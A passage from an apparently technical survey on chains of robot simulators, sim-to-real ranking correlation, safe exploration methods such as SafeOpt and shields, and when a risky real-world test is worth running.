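A lower-level simulator may overestimate an action's value by any amount, which only wastes some samples at higher levels. It must never underestimate the value by more than β, because the learner might then never try the action at a higher level. Cutler and colleagues argue that real simulators often meet this condition, since simple ones tend to leave out what can go wrong. Their simplest car simulator, for example, models every manoeuvre as working perfectly. An optimizer will exploit such a simulator, but the chain is designed to expose those exploits in the next simulator up.

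### Five actions at three levels

In Cutler and colleagues' example, a learner has to find the best of five actions, which have these average rewards:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Level 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Top level | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Top level, changed version | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

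The rewards are slightly noisy, and the learner needs 20 samples of an action to learn its reward. If it uses only the top level, it has to test all five actions there, which takes 100 samples.

With the chain, the learner spends those 100 samples at level 1 instead. No reward in the table rises from one level to the next, so the margin can be zero, and the level 1 results cap the first four actions at 0.8 and the fifth at 0.1. At level 2, the learner tests only the first four actions, using 80 samples. Actions 3 and 4 are worth only 0.6 there, so at the top level it tests only actions 1 and 2, using 40 samples instead of 100.

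Level 1 contributes less than level 2. Without level 1, the learner would still need only 40 samples at the top level, but it would need 100 at level 2 instead of 80. Level 1 therefore uses 100 samples to save 20 at level 2, which is worthwhile only if a level 2 sample takes more than five times the resources of a level 1 sample.

In the changed version, actions 1 and 2 are worth only 0.4 at the top level, which contradicts the levels below. A learner with one-way transfer, which never goes back down, needs 80 samples at the top, while the two-way learner needs 60. The two-way learner takes the poor results for actions 1 and 2 back to level 2 and looks there for the best remaining action. Each learner takes 240 samples in total, but the two-way learner tests one more action at level 2 and one fewer at the top.

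### Limits on samples and level changes

Cutler and colleagues prove that the learner won't try an action at a given level or above if the action's value at that level is below the best real value by more than the sum of the margins from that level to the top, plus a small allowance for sampling error. So, with high probability, every action tried at the top level is either nearly the best or one that only the top level could rule out.

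The margins add up, so wide margins make the lower levels less useful. If both margins in the example were 0.4, level 1 could rule out only actions worth less than 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and no action is worth less than 0.

The learner also can't switch levels indefinitely, because it has to learn something new before each move. When it chooses among separate actions, it changes levels at most A × D times, where A is the number of actions and D the number of levels. In the example, that limit is 15. In tasks with many states, the limit is D + 2D|Σ|, where |Σ| is the number of unknown quantities in a simulator's transitions and rewards. Each move down needs at least one newly learned quantity, so there are at most D|Σ| moves down, and moves up can outnumber them by at most D. With three levels and 1,000 unknown quantities in each, the limit is 6,003 changes.

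### A puddle and a model car

Cutler and colleagues first tested the method on a grid where stepping into a puddle is heavily penalized. Level 1 had no puddle, level 2 had most of it but with a gap through the worst part, and the top level had all of it. The learner at first did badly at the top level because it tried to use the gap, an exploit of level 2. It then passed the bad result down to level 2 and found a way around the puddle there. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the method needed fewer than half as many top-level samples as one-way transfer, which had to explore almost the whole puddle at the top level.

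They then used a radio-controlled car that had to lap an indoor track as fast as possible. Level 1 assumed that the car followed its commands exactly, and level 2 modelled the car's dynamics, including wheel slip. Level 2 became less accurate above about 2 metres per second, and the available speeds went up to 3.5, so driving the real car could still provide information that level 2 lacked.

In one experiment, the learner picked a turning radius and two speeds for a three-lap run, which gave 125 combinations. It had to try each combination twice on the real car before treating it as known, so without simulators it would have needed at least 250 real trials. Both chain methods found the best combination within 60 real trials, and two-way transfer used fewer than half as many as one-way transfer. In another experiment, the learner chose a new radius and speed on each of the four segments of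 a lap, and two-way transfer needed 35% fewer real samples. Lap times were about 3.7 seconds with both methods. Each average covers only three learning runs, so the savings are rough estimates.

This learner treats each combination of state and action separately, so knowing how the car handles at one speed doesn't help it predict how the car handles at a slightly higher one. *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Suryan, Gondhalekar and Tokekar, 2017) replaces the separate counts with a model that predicts the results of untried actions from similar ones and estimates its own uncertainty. The new learner moves to a better simulator when its recent uncertainty is low, and returns to the lower one when that simulator's prediction for the next action is too uncertain. In navigation tasks, it learned faster than the original method and used fewer samples at the highest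 level.

### Whether a simulator deserves its place

Developers can run the same policies in the simulator and on the real robot to see whether the scores match, since nobody can check the margin condition for every state and action.

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020) did this for Habitat, a simulator of building interiors used for a navigation competition in 2019. They scanned a real room in three arrangements of obstacles and sent nine navigation agents along the same routes in the room and in its simulated copy. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours.

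With the competition's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly all the agents succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real success rates varied widely. One cause was that agents in Habitat slid along walls they hit, whereas the real robot stopped. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line, even where that line ran through the wall, so it recorded some paths as shorter than the shortest possible path.

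| | Sliding allowed | Sliding disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for a score that also rewards short paths | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of agents in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

On the score that rewards short paths, an agent with an ordinary colour camera got 0.69 in the original simulator and one with a depth camera got 0.64. On the real robot they got 0.44 and 0.59, so the colour agent's policy was an exploit. After the repair, which disabled sliding, they got 0.42 and 0.58 in the simulator, very close to the real scores and in the same order.

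The improved correlations are probably somewhat too high because of the optimizer's curse. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of simulated motor noise, and picked the best using the same nine agents. With so few agents, the 95% interval around 0.844 is also wide, running from about 0.41 to 0.97 by a standard approximation. The best setting had no motor noise, even though the noise model came from measurements of this type of robot, so adding a realistic-looking detail can make a simulator's predictions worse.

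### How well simulators ranked robot policies in 2026

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators on the same nine tabletop tasks, using five policies that follow written instructions. The table shows the rank correlation between simulated and real results under four kinds of change to the tasks. A value of 1 means the simulator ranked all five policies in the same order as the real trials, and 0 means the two rankings were uncorrelated.

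| Change to the task | SIMPLER | VLA-Arena | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Positions of objects | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Wording of instructions | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unfamiliar objects | not tested | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.400 | 0.575 | 0.700 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies perfectly when the wording changed but gave no useful ranking when the lighting changed, so a simulator can be reliable for one question and not for another. A random order of five policies would reach 0.7 about 12% of the time, so no single figure in the table is strong evidence.

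The same study measures how much a wrong ranking matters. For each policy, it looks at the other policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and takes the largest real difference in success rate. This averages 3 percentage points for REALM and nearly 13 for SIMPLER. Briefly training the policies on REALM's own scenes raised the simulator's average rank correlation to 0.875. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With 20, the simulator was worse at showing which changes hurt a policy most than it was without this training.

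A simulator can rank policies well but predict their success rates poorly. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) reports that the policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in 8 of 9 comparisons, although the predicted success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average. In the ninth, the real success rates were 40% and 35%, but the simulated ones were 37.5% and 73.75%, so even a large simulated gap can favor the wrong policy.

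Learned video models can also serve as a level in the chain. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran eight policies in a video model, starting from camera images in a public record of real robot trials. The simulated scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the real leaderboard, and all 4,186 runs took 100 GPU-hours. Sometimes an object vanished from the video just as a policy was about to put it down, which a yes-or-no judge would count as the policy's failure. *RoboWorld* instead used an automatic judge that scored progress from 0 to 5, checked the wrist camera's view for such faults, and gave credit for progress made before the fault. A judge also has to recognize faults that help a policy, such as a box jumping into the robot's hand.

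X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.84 for a simulator that its developers had calibrated against real robots, using a model trained only on real data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found strong correlations on four tasks, also with policies trained on real data. Such policies had no chance to learn the simulators' faults. Habitat's agents had each trained in simulation for 500 million steps, and their success rates showed almost no correlation with reality until the developers removed the fault. A high correlation for policies trained elsewhere is therefore weak evidence about plans that an optimizer finds inside the simulator. Developers should measure the correlation of each simulator in the chain again, using policies optimized at the levels below it.

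### Using a cheap simulator without trusting its rankings

A biased simulator can still make real data more useful. In *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025) use one only to cancel out chance variation in the results. They run the policy on the target system and again in the simulator, starting from the same state and using the same random numbers to choose actions. They also run it many more times in the simulator to find its average result there.

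Suppose the real run earns 12, its simulated twin earns 25, and the simulated average is 20. The twin was lucky by 5, so the real run was probably lucky too, and a full correction lowers its result to 7. If the simulator overrated every run by 100, the twin would earn 125 and the average would be 120, so the correction would still be 5. The method applies this arithmetic to the estimates that decide how to adjust the policy. With the best choice of correction, their variance falls to

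(1 − ρ²) × the original variance,

where ρ is the correlation between real runs and their twins. At a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls to 19%, as if there were about five times as many real runs. At 0.6, it falls only to 64%. The sign doesn't matter, and the method worked even with a simulator whose rewards were the exact negative of the real ones.

Liu, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradients Stabilize Data-Scarce Reinforcement Learning*, found that the earlier version built on PPO sometimes did worse than PPO without a simulator. Their new version repeatedly restarts the simulated twins from recorded real states so that they stay similar, which introduces some bias, and drops the correction when the evidence for it is weak. On the hardest of their simulated walking tasks, with the smallest data budgets, it matched PPO trained on 16 times as much target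 data. It also trained a real robot arm with four real runs per update. But every update runs the current policy on the real arm, so the method saves data but doesn't screen out bad plans before the arm tries them.

*Multi-Fidelity Hybrid Reinforcement Learning via Information Gain Maximization* (Sifaou and Simeone, 2025) combines a fixed set of real recordings with several simulators. Three policies are trained on different random halves of the recordings. In each round, the learner picks the simulator expected to reveal the most about which policy is best per unit of simulation budget. If no simulator would reveal enough for the budget it uses, the learner picks the most accurate one. In a simulated running task, this method beat using only the simulator that required the least budget, only the most accurate one, or all of them with equal shares of the budget, though equal shares came close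 when the budget was large.

A chain of simulators can also help a reviewer find failures faster. In *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*, Beard and Baheri (2022) trained an adversary to intercept another agent on a small grid, using a simple simulator that ignored how puddles slow movement and an accurate one that included it. They rechecked every failure in the accurate simulator and discarded those that didn't occur there. Early in the search, the chain found up to about six times as many failures per sample as the accurate simulator alone, but this advantage disappeared as the search converged. Here the margin condition applies to attacks. If a simple simulator makes a real weakness look hard to attack, the search may never test that weakness in the most accurate simulator.

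### Errors that the simulators share

If three simulators each wrongly pass 10% of bad plans, and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of bad plans get past all three. If they all pass the same 10%, the second and third simulators catch no bad plans that the first one missed.

Different simulators can easily share the same error, as sliding along walls shows. Kadian and colleagues note that sliding was the default in two other simulators, MINOS and DeepMind Lab, and common in Gibson and AI2-THOR. It makes movement smooth for human users, so the developers of many simulators had the same reason to include it. A team that checked its Habitat agents in those simulators could have seen the same shortcut succeed each time and taken the agreement as confirmation. Simulators that use the same physics engine, or whose developers tuned them on the same recordings, may share errors for similar reasons.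 When choosing another simulator, it helps to check which of the current one's known faults it lacks.

### Good plans that a lower level rejects

Suppose action 5 in the example is really worth 0.9, but its value at level 1 is still 0.1. With a margin of zero, its cap stays at 0.1, so the learner never tries it at higher levels and settles for an action worth 0.8. The learner also sees no prediction gap that would reveal the mistake. A margin of 0.8 would prevent this, but level 1 could then rule out almost no actions.

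Much smaller errors can have the same effect. *DREAM* (2026) describes simulated copies of real scenes that ranked three policies correctly on both tasks but gave success rates that were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Suppose policy A really succeeds 80% of the time and policy B 85%, but the simulator gives A 73% and B 71%, both errors within that range. The learner tries A on the real robot first, measures 80%, and stops because B's cap is only 71%. Adding a margin of 14 points would raise B's cap to 85%, and the learner would test B too.

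Developers can estimate the margin from policies they have run at both levels, but that sample usually leaves out the policies they rejected at the lower level. They could fill this gap by testing a few randomly chosen rejected policies at the higher level. If one of these does well, the margin is too small or the lower simulator needs repair.

### Errors in the top simulator

Cutler and colleagues' guarantees apply to the top level, which in their car experiments was the real car. If the top level is also a simulator, the learner finds the best plan for that simulator, even if the plan exploits the simulator's errors. Suppose action 1 in the example is worth 0.8 in the top simulator and 0.3 in reality. The learner would still take 40 samples in the top simulator, choose action 1 and stop, and its results would contain no sign of the error.

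Sifaou and Simeone's guarantee has the same gap. Their method is for cases where the learner can't interact with the real system, but the proof assumes that the most accurate simulator is identical to the real system. A larger budget then brings the learner closer to the best policy for that simulator, which may not be the best one for the real system.

Adding lower-fidelity simulators below the top one makes it easier to find the plan that scores best in the top simulator, but it adds no information about where that simulator is wrong. That information has to come from the real system, and the safest way to start collecting it is with guarded trials that stay within limits the team already knows are safe.

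## Running real trials inside known safe limits

In a guarded trial, the team has good reason to expect no damage even if its best model is wrong. The team starts from a policy or a region of settings it already knows is safe. It then runs only plans that would be safe under every model still consistent with the data, and widens the region as results come in.

Guarded methods stay optimistic about reward but are pessimistic about safety, so a single model that predicts damage rules a plan out. Suppose the robot may cause at most 5 points of damage per run, and its remaining models make these predictions:

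| | Return | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | 40 | 0 to 1 |
| Squeeze | 30 to 70 | 0 to 100 |
| Scoop | 20 to 60 | 0 to 3 |

A learner that was optimistic about both columns would squeeze the box. One that was pessimistic about both would always lift it by the handle, which has the highest guaranteed return. The guarded learner rules out the squeeze and tries the scoop, which may be worth 60 and does at most 3 points of damage under any of the models.

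### Widening the safe region

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm for choosing among settings, such as the parameters of a controller. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a limit on how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next.

Suppose a team is tuning the stiffness of a robot arm's controller. The safety margin is how much more the arm could shake before it damaged itself. At a stiffness of 0, the margin is 1.0 cm, and the team knows that the margin changes by at most 2 cm per unit of stiffness. At stiffness x, the margin is therefore at least 1.0 − 2x cm, so every setting up to 0.5 is safe.

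The team runs a trial at 0.5 and measures a margin of 0.6. Beyond that point the margin is at least 0.6 − 2(x − 0.5), so the safe region now extends to 0.8. If the team had measured a margin of 0, the worst case that the limit allowed, the region would not have grown.

Suppose the real margin goes on falling by 1 per unit and reaches zero at 1.1. The next trials then give these results:

| Stiffness tested | Measured margin | Safe region extends to |
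|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.025 |

After the first trial, each new one halves the distance between the edge of the region and 1.1, but none crosses it.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt uses the low end of a confidence interval. If the measurement at 0.5 could be off by 0.1, the margin counts as 0.5 and the region extends only to 0.75. The intervals come from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose predictions become less precise farther from the data.

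SafeOpt considers safe settings that might be the best and those where a good result might extend the safe region, then tests the one with the widest confidence interval. Sui and colleagues compared it with a simpler method that always tried the safe setting whose reward could be highest. On randomly generated problems, the simpler method sometimes ignored low-reward settings at the edge of its safe region and never discovered the better settings beyond them. Some trials therefore have to serve only to widen the region.

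### A safe region that the method never reaches

Suppose the arm resonates with its load at a stiffness between 1.1 and 1.4 and shakes hard enough to break. Above 1.4 it is steady again, and the best setting is 2.0. SafeOpt will never test 2.0, however many trials it runs.

The margin is zero where the unsafe band begins, so at a distance g before the band it is at most 2g. By the same limit, a margin of 2g extends the safe region by g, exactly to the start of the band.

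For this reason, the theorem for SafeOpt covers only the settings that the algorithm can safely reach. With high probability, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting, and after a finite number of trials it finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one. To get to 2.0, the team would need a second safe starting point above 1.4, for example from the manufacturer's tests. In a repair loop, model errors beyond such a gap stay uncorrected.

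Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recorded muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely chose an option below the safety threshold, whereas a standard optimistic algorithm soon chose one.

### Staying where recovery is possible

An action that does no harm in itself can leave a robot in a position where it cannot avoid falling. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) therefore define safety as the ability to recover. They look for a *region of attraction*, a set of states from which the current policy always brings the system back to its target without leaving the set.

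To find one, they use a *Lyapunov function*, which gives each state a number, like the height of a ball in a bowl, with zero at the target. If the policy lowers this number at every step from any state below a certain threshold, the system stays below that threshold and eventually settles at the target. Because the learned model is uncertain, they require the number to fall even for the worst next state within the model's confidence interval. They check this on a grid of states, with an extra allowance for the states in between.

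The learner may then try an unfamiliar action if its worst predicted result is still inside the region, since the current policy can recover from there. Suppose the region contains all states with a height of up to 10. The learner may take an action predicted to lead to a height of 8, give or take 1, but not one predicted to lead to 8, give or take 3, which could reach 11. It picks the permitted action with the most uncertain predicted result, then updates the model, the policy and the region.

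In a test on a simulated pendulum, the motor was too weak to recover from a large tilt, and the initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum had never fallen.

However, the confidence intervals the theorem requires were so wide that Berkenkamp and colleagues used two standard deviations instead. That makes the check reliable for any one state but not for all of them together. If errors are normally distributed, the real value exceeds the upper limit at a given state about 2.3% of the time. With 100 independent states, it would exceed at least one limit about 90% of the time. Neighbouring states have similar errors, so the true figure is lower, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

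### Three recent algorithms

Three recent algorithms apply these ideas to larger problems. They keep reward separate from cost, which might be 1 for each collision, and they count a policy as safe if its *expected* total cost per run stays within a budget. This standard allows some accidents. If a broken arm has a cost of 1 and the budget is 0.1, a policy that breaks the arm in one run out of ten counts as safe.

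*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) works in two phases. In the first, it ignores the task's reward and considers only policies that stay within the budget under every plausible model. Of these, it runs the one expected to pass through the most uncertain states. As uncertainty shrinks, more policies qualify. In the second phase, it maximizes reward among the qualifying policies.

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, every run respects the budget and the final policy is close to the best one that can be reached safely. The number of runs required grows at least as fast as the sixth power of their length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by 64 or more.

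Over ten runs each on a pendulum and a cart-pole, ActSafe with Gaussian processes had no safety violations. A version that planned using only the model's best guess was unsafe, but ActSafe's caution led to a lower final reward.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues used an ensemble of neural networks. An untrained network can't predict which actions are safe, so they did not penalize unsafe behavior during 200,000 warm-up steps. After that, ActSafe broke the limit far less than earlier methods, and only once in three tasks with rare rewards. A team with a real robot would have to collect the warm-up data where failures do little harm.

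*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that gets less reward than it could. Its algorithm, SOOPER, tracks the safety cost accumulated during each run. Before each action, it estimates an upper bound on the expected further cost if the cautious policy took over after that action. If this estimate plus the cost so far would reach the budget, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

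Suppose the budget is 10 and the run has used 4 so far. An action with a worst-case estimate of 5 goes ahead, because it would bring the total to 9. An action with an estimate of 7 would bring the total to 11, so the cautious policy takes over instead. The takeover happens in time because the check on the previous action already showed that the cautious policy could finish from here within the budget.

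Interrupting a trial prevents the model from learning what the blocked action would have done, so it may keep its error. SOOPER prevents the optimizer from exploiting that error by ending each simulated run where the cautious policy would take over. From that point, the policy being trained gets credit only for a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn. When Wendl and colleagues removed this rule, costs remained high in both tasks they tested.

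A proof shows that SOOPER respects the budget in every run with high probability, and that its regret, the reward lost during learning, grows more slowly than the number of runs. ActSafe's theorem does not limit this loss. In tests, SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five simulated tasks where the cautious policy had trained under slightly wrong dynamics. It also trained a real radio-controlled car to drive around three tyres. The car roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward and stayed within the budget in all five repeats.

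Such theorems use the worst case over infinitely many models, which in general nobody can compute, so working programs approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap with an algorithm, SBSRL, that instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget on each one. If at least one of these models is close enough to the truth, the policy also meets the full budget in reality.

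If 1% of random draws were close enough, the algorithm would need about 300 draws for a 95% chance of including one. Vignola and colleagues used 30 in their experiments with Gaussian processes, which would give a 26% chance. They also used a faster sampling method that their proof doesn't cover. Their safety results are therefore evidence that the method works in practice, but they don't follow from the theorem.

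SBSRL requires each policy to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this minimum, no further exploration is necessary. If no safe policy can meet it, the algorithm stops because little is left to learn inside its region.

SBSRL had no violations on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, while a version that checked only the best guess had violations on both. Another sampling method exceeded the cart-pole limit of 1.5 by about 0.13, apparently in one of five repeats, judging from the reported mean and spread. On a real car, a version with five neural networks, which started from earlier real recordings, stayed within its limit in three repeats.

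| | As and colleagues | Wendl and colleagues | Vignola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | Worst case over plausible models | Cost so far plus the cautious policy's worst case | Every sampled model |
| Exploration | Separate first phase | Bonus for uncertainty | Minimum uncertainty per run |
| Violations in simulation | None with Gaussian processes, some with images | None in five tasks | None in two tasks |
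| Violations on a real car | No such test | None in five repeats | None in three repeats |

The tests on real cars are encouraging but small. By the calculation used earlier for clean searches, five repeats without a violation are still compatible with a violation rate of up to 45%, and three are compatible with a rate of up to 63%.

### Shields that block single actions

A *shield* checks each action just before the robot takes it and blocks the action if the risk is too high. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield that tracks how much risk the robot may still take.

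Suppose a robot on a roof is allowed at most a 5% chance of falling during the rest of its run. In 10 of 100 earlier trials, a certain step took it to the edge, where the chance of a fall is 40% even with the best policy. A shield that uses the observed rate estimates the risk at 10% × 40% = 4% and allows the step. But with 100 trials, the true chance of reaching the edge could be as high as 18%, for a risk of 7.2%, so a robust shield, which uses that upper limit, blocks the step. If the robot had reached the edge in 100 of 1,000 trials, the upper limit would be about 12% and the risk 4.8%, so the robust shield would allow the step.

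Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under all the transition probabilities in the learned range. In their experiments, a shield that relied on point estimates sometimes failed to keep the robot safe. Their shield needs data from earlier runs or a simulator before it can start. It also needs a finite description of the states that matter for safety.

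Developers can add a shield to almost any learning algorithm, but As and colleagues point out that the shield can make exploration arbitrarily bad. If it blocks the first step of every route to new data, the robot keeps recording the same data.

The choice of backup also affects how quickly a robot learns. Wendl and colleagues trained a simulated robot to find a goal half the usual size. The robot stayed within the budget with a backup that only braked, but it learned more slowly than with a cautious policy that could already reach a larger goal.

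### What the guarantees assume

All these methods need a safe policy to start from. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) points out that an accurate model of danger requires data from dangerous states, but avoiding those states entirely requires knowing in advance where they are. Teams often get their first safe policy from a simulator, which only works if they know how far the simulator can differ from reality. Otherwise, the starting policy may itself be an exploit.

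The limit on how fast safety can change also has to be right. If the arm's margin could change by 4 per unit of stiffness instead of 2, it could be as low as −1.0 at a stiffness of 0.5, and the first trial might break the arm. According to *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, the way most methods use such limits adds another critical parameter that someone has to set. SafeOpt can avoid an explicit limit by relying on the Gaussian process's intervals, but their width also depends on how smooth the developers assume the function is.

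A backup has to work from wherever it takes over. A car that travels at 3 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop. If its commands take a tenth of a second to arrive, it needs 2.55 metres. A backup designed without accounting for that delay would hit an obstacle 2.4 metres away.

### Errors that the model is sure about

The remaining assumption, that the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, is the hardest to check. If the real system lies within the model's intervals everywhere, the safety theorems cover every policy that passes the check, however extensively an optimizer searches. But if the intervals are wrong in even one region, a policy that enters it can pass the check and still cause damage. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimization tends to favour actions whose results the model predicts too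 optimistically, which makes optimized policies likely to enter such regions.

Suppose a robot has an ensemble of five networks, all trained on recordings in which nobody pulled a box's handle hard enough to break it. All five predict that a hard pull will lift the box quickly and do no damage. The worst predicted damage is therefore zero, and the filter lets the pull through. Drawing more models from the same source or increasing the penalty for disagreement doesn't help, since the models don't disagree.

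The same can happen with the stiffness setting. Suppose the arm also resonates in a very narrow band around 0.3, where the margin drops faster than the team assumed it could. The team has inferred from the margin at 0 that 0.3 is safe, and the trial at 0.5 didn't contradict this, so the arm will break the first time an optimizer selects 0.3.

Testing the intervals on old recordings gives only weak protection, because an optimizer seeks out states that are rare in those recordings. The safe policy in Latyshev and colleagues' system doesn't remove the problem either. The robot follows a new plan only if the plan's predicted reward is at least as high as the safe policy's and its predicted cost is no higher. But both predictions come from the same learned networks, and the comparison uses averages instead of worst cases.

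Limits that don't depend on the learned model, such as the cap on the G1's joint movements, can keep some of these errors from causing damage. If the motor can't pull hard enough to break the handle, the ensemble's mistake about hard pulls is harmless. Without such a limit, researchers discover a confident error only when the trial causes damage. They can then use the recording to correct all five networks, provided that the robot and everything around it can be repaired.

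## When the test could itself be the catastrophe

Data from a failed trial is useful only if something is left to improve. Suppose a planner controls a chemical reactor that has always run at 200 °C or below. Its model predicts that batches at 240 °C would be worth more and just as safe. An engineer suspects an exploit, because the model has no data from above 200 °C, where the reaction might run away and destroy the plant. The only direct check is to run a batch at 240 °C.

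If the engineer is right, running the check destroys the plant. If the team refuses to run it, any error in the model remains, and the planner will probably propose 240 °C again after the next refit. The team may also be giving up a better process unnecessarily. Raising the temperature a few degrees at a time, as a guarded method would, helps only if warning signs appear before the danger does.

### Why low regret is not enough

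A *catastrophe* is a loss that nobody can undo and later learning can't make up for. Suppose a learner can lose at most 1 per round and its regret grows as the square root of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, it could still make about 100 mistakes of the largest possible size over 10,000 rounds. A robot can drop 100 boxes and still learn to lift them, but that many mistakes would be unacceptable in an industrial plant where each one could cause an explosion.

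Small risks also add up. A policy that is safe with probability 0.9999 at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). A 99% chance would require a risk of about one in a million per step.

Many proofs avoid the problem by allowing resets or by assuming that the system can get back to any state from any other. Others measure a learner's performance only against the best it could still achieve from its present state, so a controller that has destroyed its plant counts as performing perfectly, because no policy could do better from there.

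### Agents that must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even that lenient standard is dangerous to meet. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if its value eventually approaches the best value still attainable from its current situation. The theorem applies to agents that are asymptotically optimal in every environment a computer could simulate.

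Suppose such an agent has stopped trying some action. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the agent next tries that action, then give the maximum reward forever. The agent's records would be the same in both environments. If it never tries the action again, it falls short of the best value forever in the second one, so it isn't asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent therefore has to keep trying every action, and every finite sequence of actions, in any situation that keeps recurring.

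If one of those sequences has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, the agent's chance of surviving is at most about 5% after 300 tries and about 0.004% after 1,000. With unlimited tries, it is zero. The agent can avoid destruction only if the opportunity to destroy itself disappears. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself. They assume that the real environment does not offer near-maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could stop exploring.

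One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

A sensible agent can also decide to leave a question open. In an example from the same paper, an agent can always take an action with a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time, and the agent sees a 50% chance that it never will. Trying this action early raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets 0, the probability that it will ever give 1 drops to about 1%, and another try would lower the agent's expected value below 0.46. The agent does better to stop trying, even though it may miss a reward of 1 forever.

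The theorem doesn't apply to a team that can rule out some environments in advance, for example because it knows some chemistry. But a repair loop can't guarantee both finding the best plan in every possible system and avoiding irreversible harm.

### What a dangerous test is worth

Suppose the engineer puts the probability of a runaway reaction at 1%. An explosion would lose 1,000, and each successful batch at 240 °C gains 1 compared with a batch at 200 °C. Suppose also that one batch settles the matter, because the reaction either always runs away at 240 °C or never does. If the plant will run N batches, the test has an average value of

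0.99 × N − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.99N − 10.

This is positive only if N is above 10.1, so the test pays only if the team will use the plan more than about ten times. The required number grows in proportion to the loss:

| Loss from an explosion | Uses needed at a 1% risk | Uses needed at a 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 1 |
| 100,000 | about 1,010 | about 100 |
| 10 million | about 101,000 | about 10,000 |

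The calculation depends on whether the 1% is the risk in each batch or the probability that the plan is faulty. If every batch carries a new 1% risk, each one loses about 9 on average, and no number of batches makes the plan worthwhile. A test is useful because it reduces doubt about the model, but sometimes the reduction is very small. If a faulty plan causes an explosion in only one batch out of ten, a test without an explosion lowers the probability of a fault from 1% to just 0.9%.

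If no number of good batches could make up for the loss, the test is worth running only if the risk is exactly zero. When the loss is very large but finite, the decision depends almost entirely on the estimated risk, which is the hardest number to check. If that estimate comes from an ensemble whose members all predict that 240 °C is safe, the test will come out as worth running.

The average loss can be infinite even if every possible loss is finite. Suppose a trial loses 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average, and there are infinitely many of them. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, prove that if a learner acts in its first round without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, that single trial can make its expected regret infinite in this way. Many standard algorithms begin without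 such a check, by trying every action once.

### Asking a mentor

A learner that can't safely test an action may be able to ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted system that tells it what to do in its present situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when a learner can gradually stop asking.

In each round of their model, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. An action's payoff is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of getting through all the rounds without one. The learner never sees the payoffs, because it can't tell from a plant surviving the day whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

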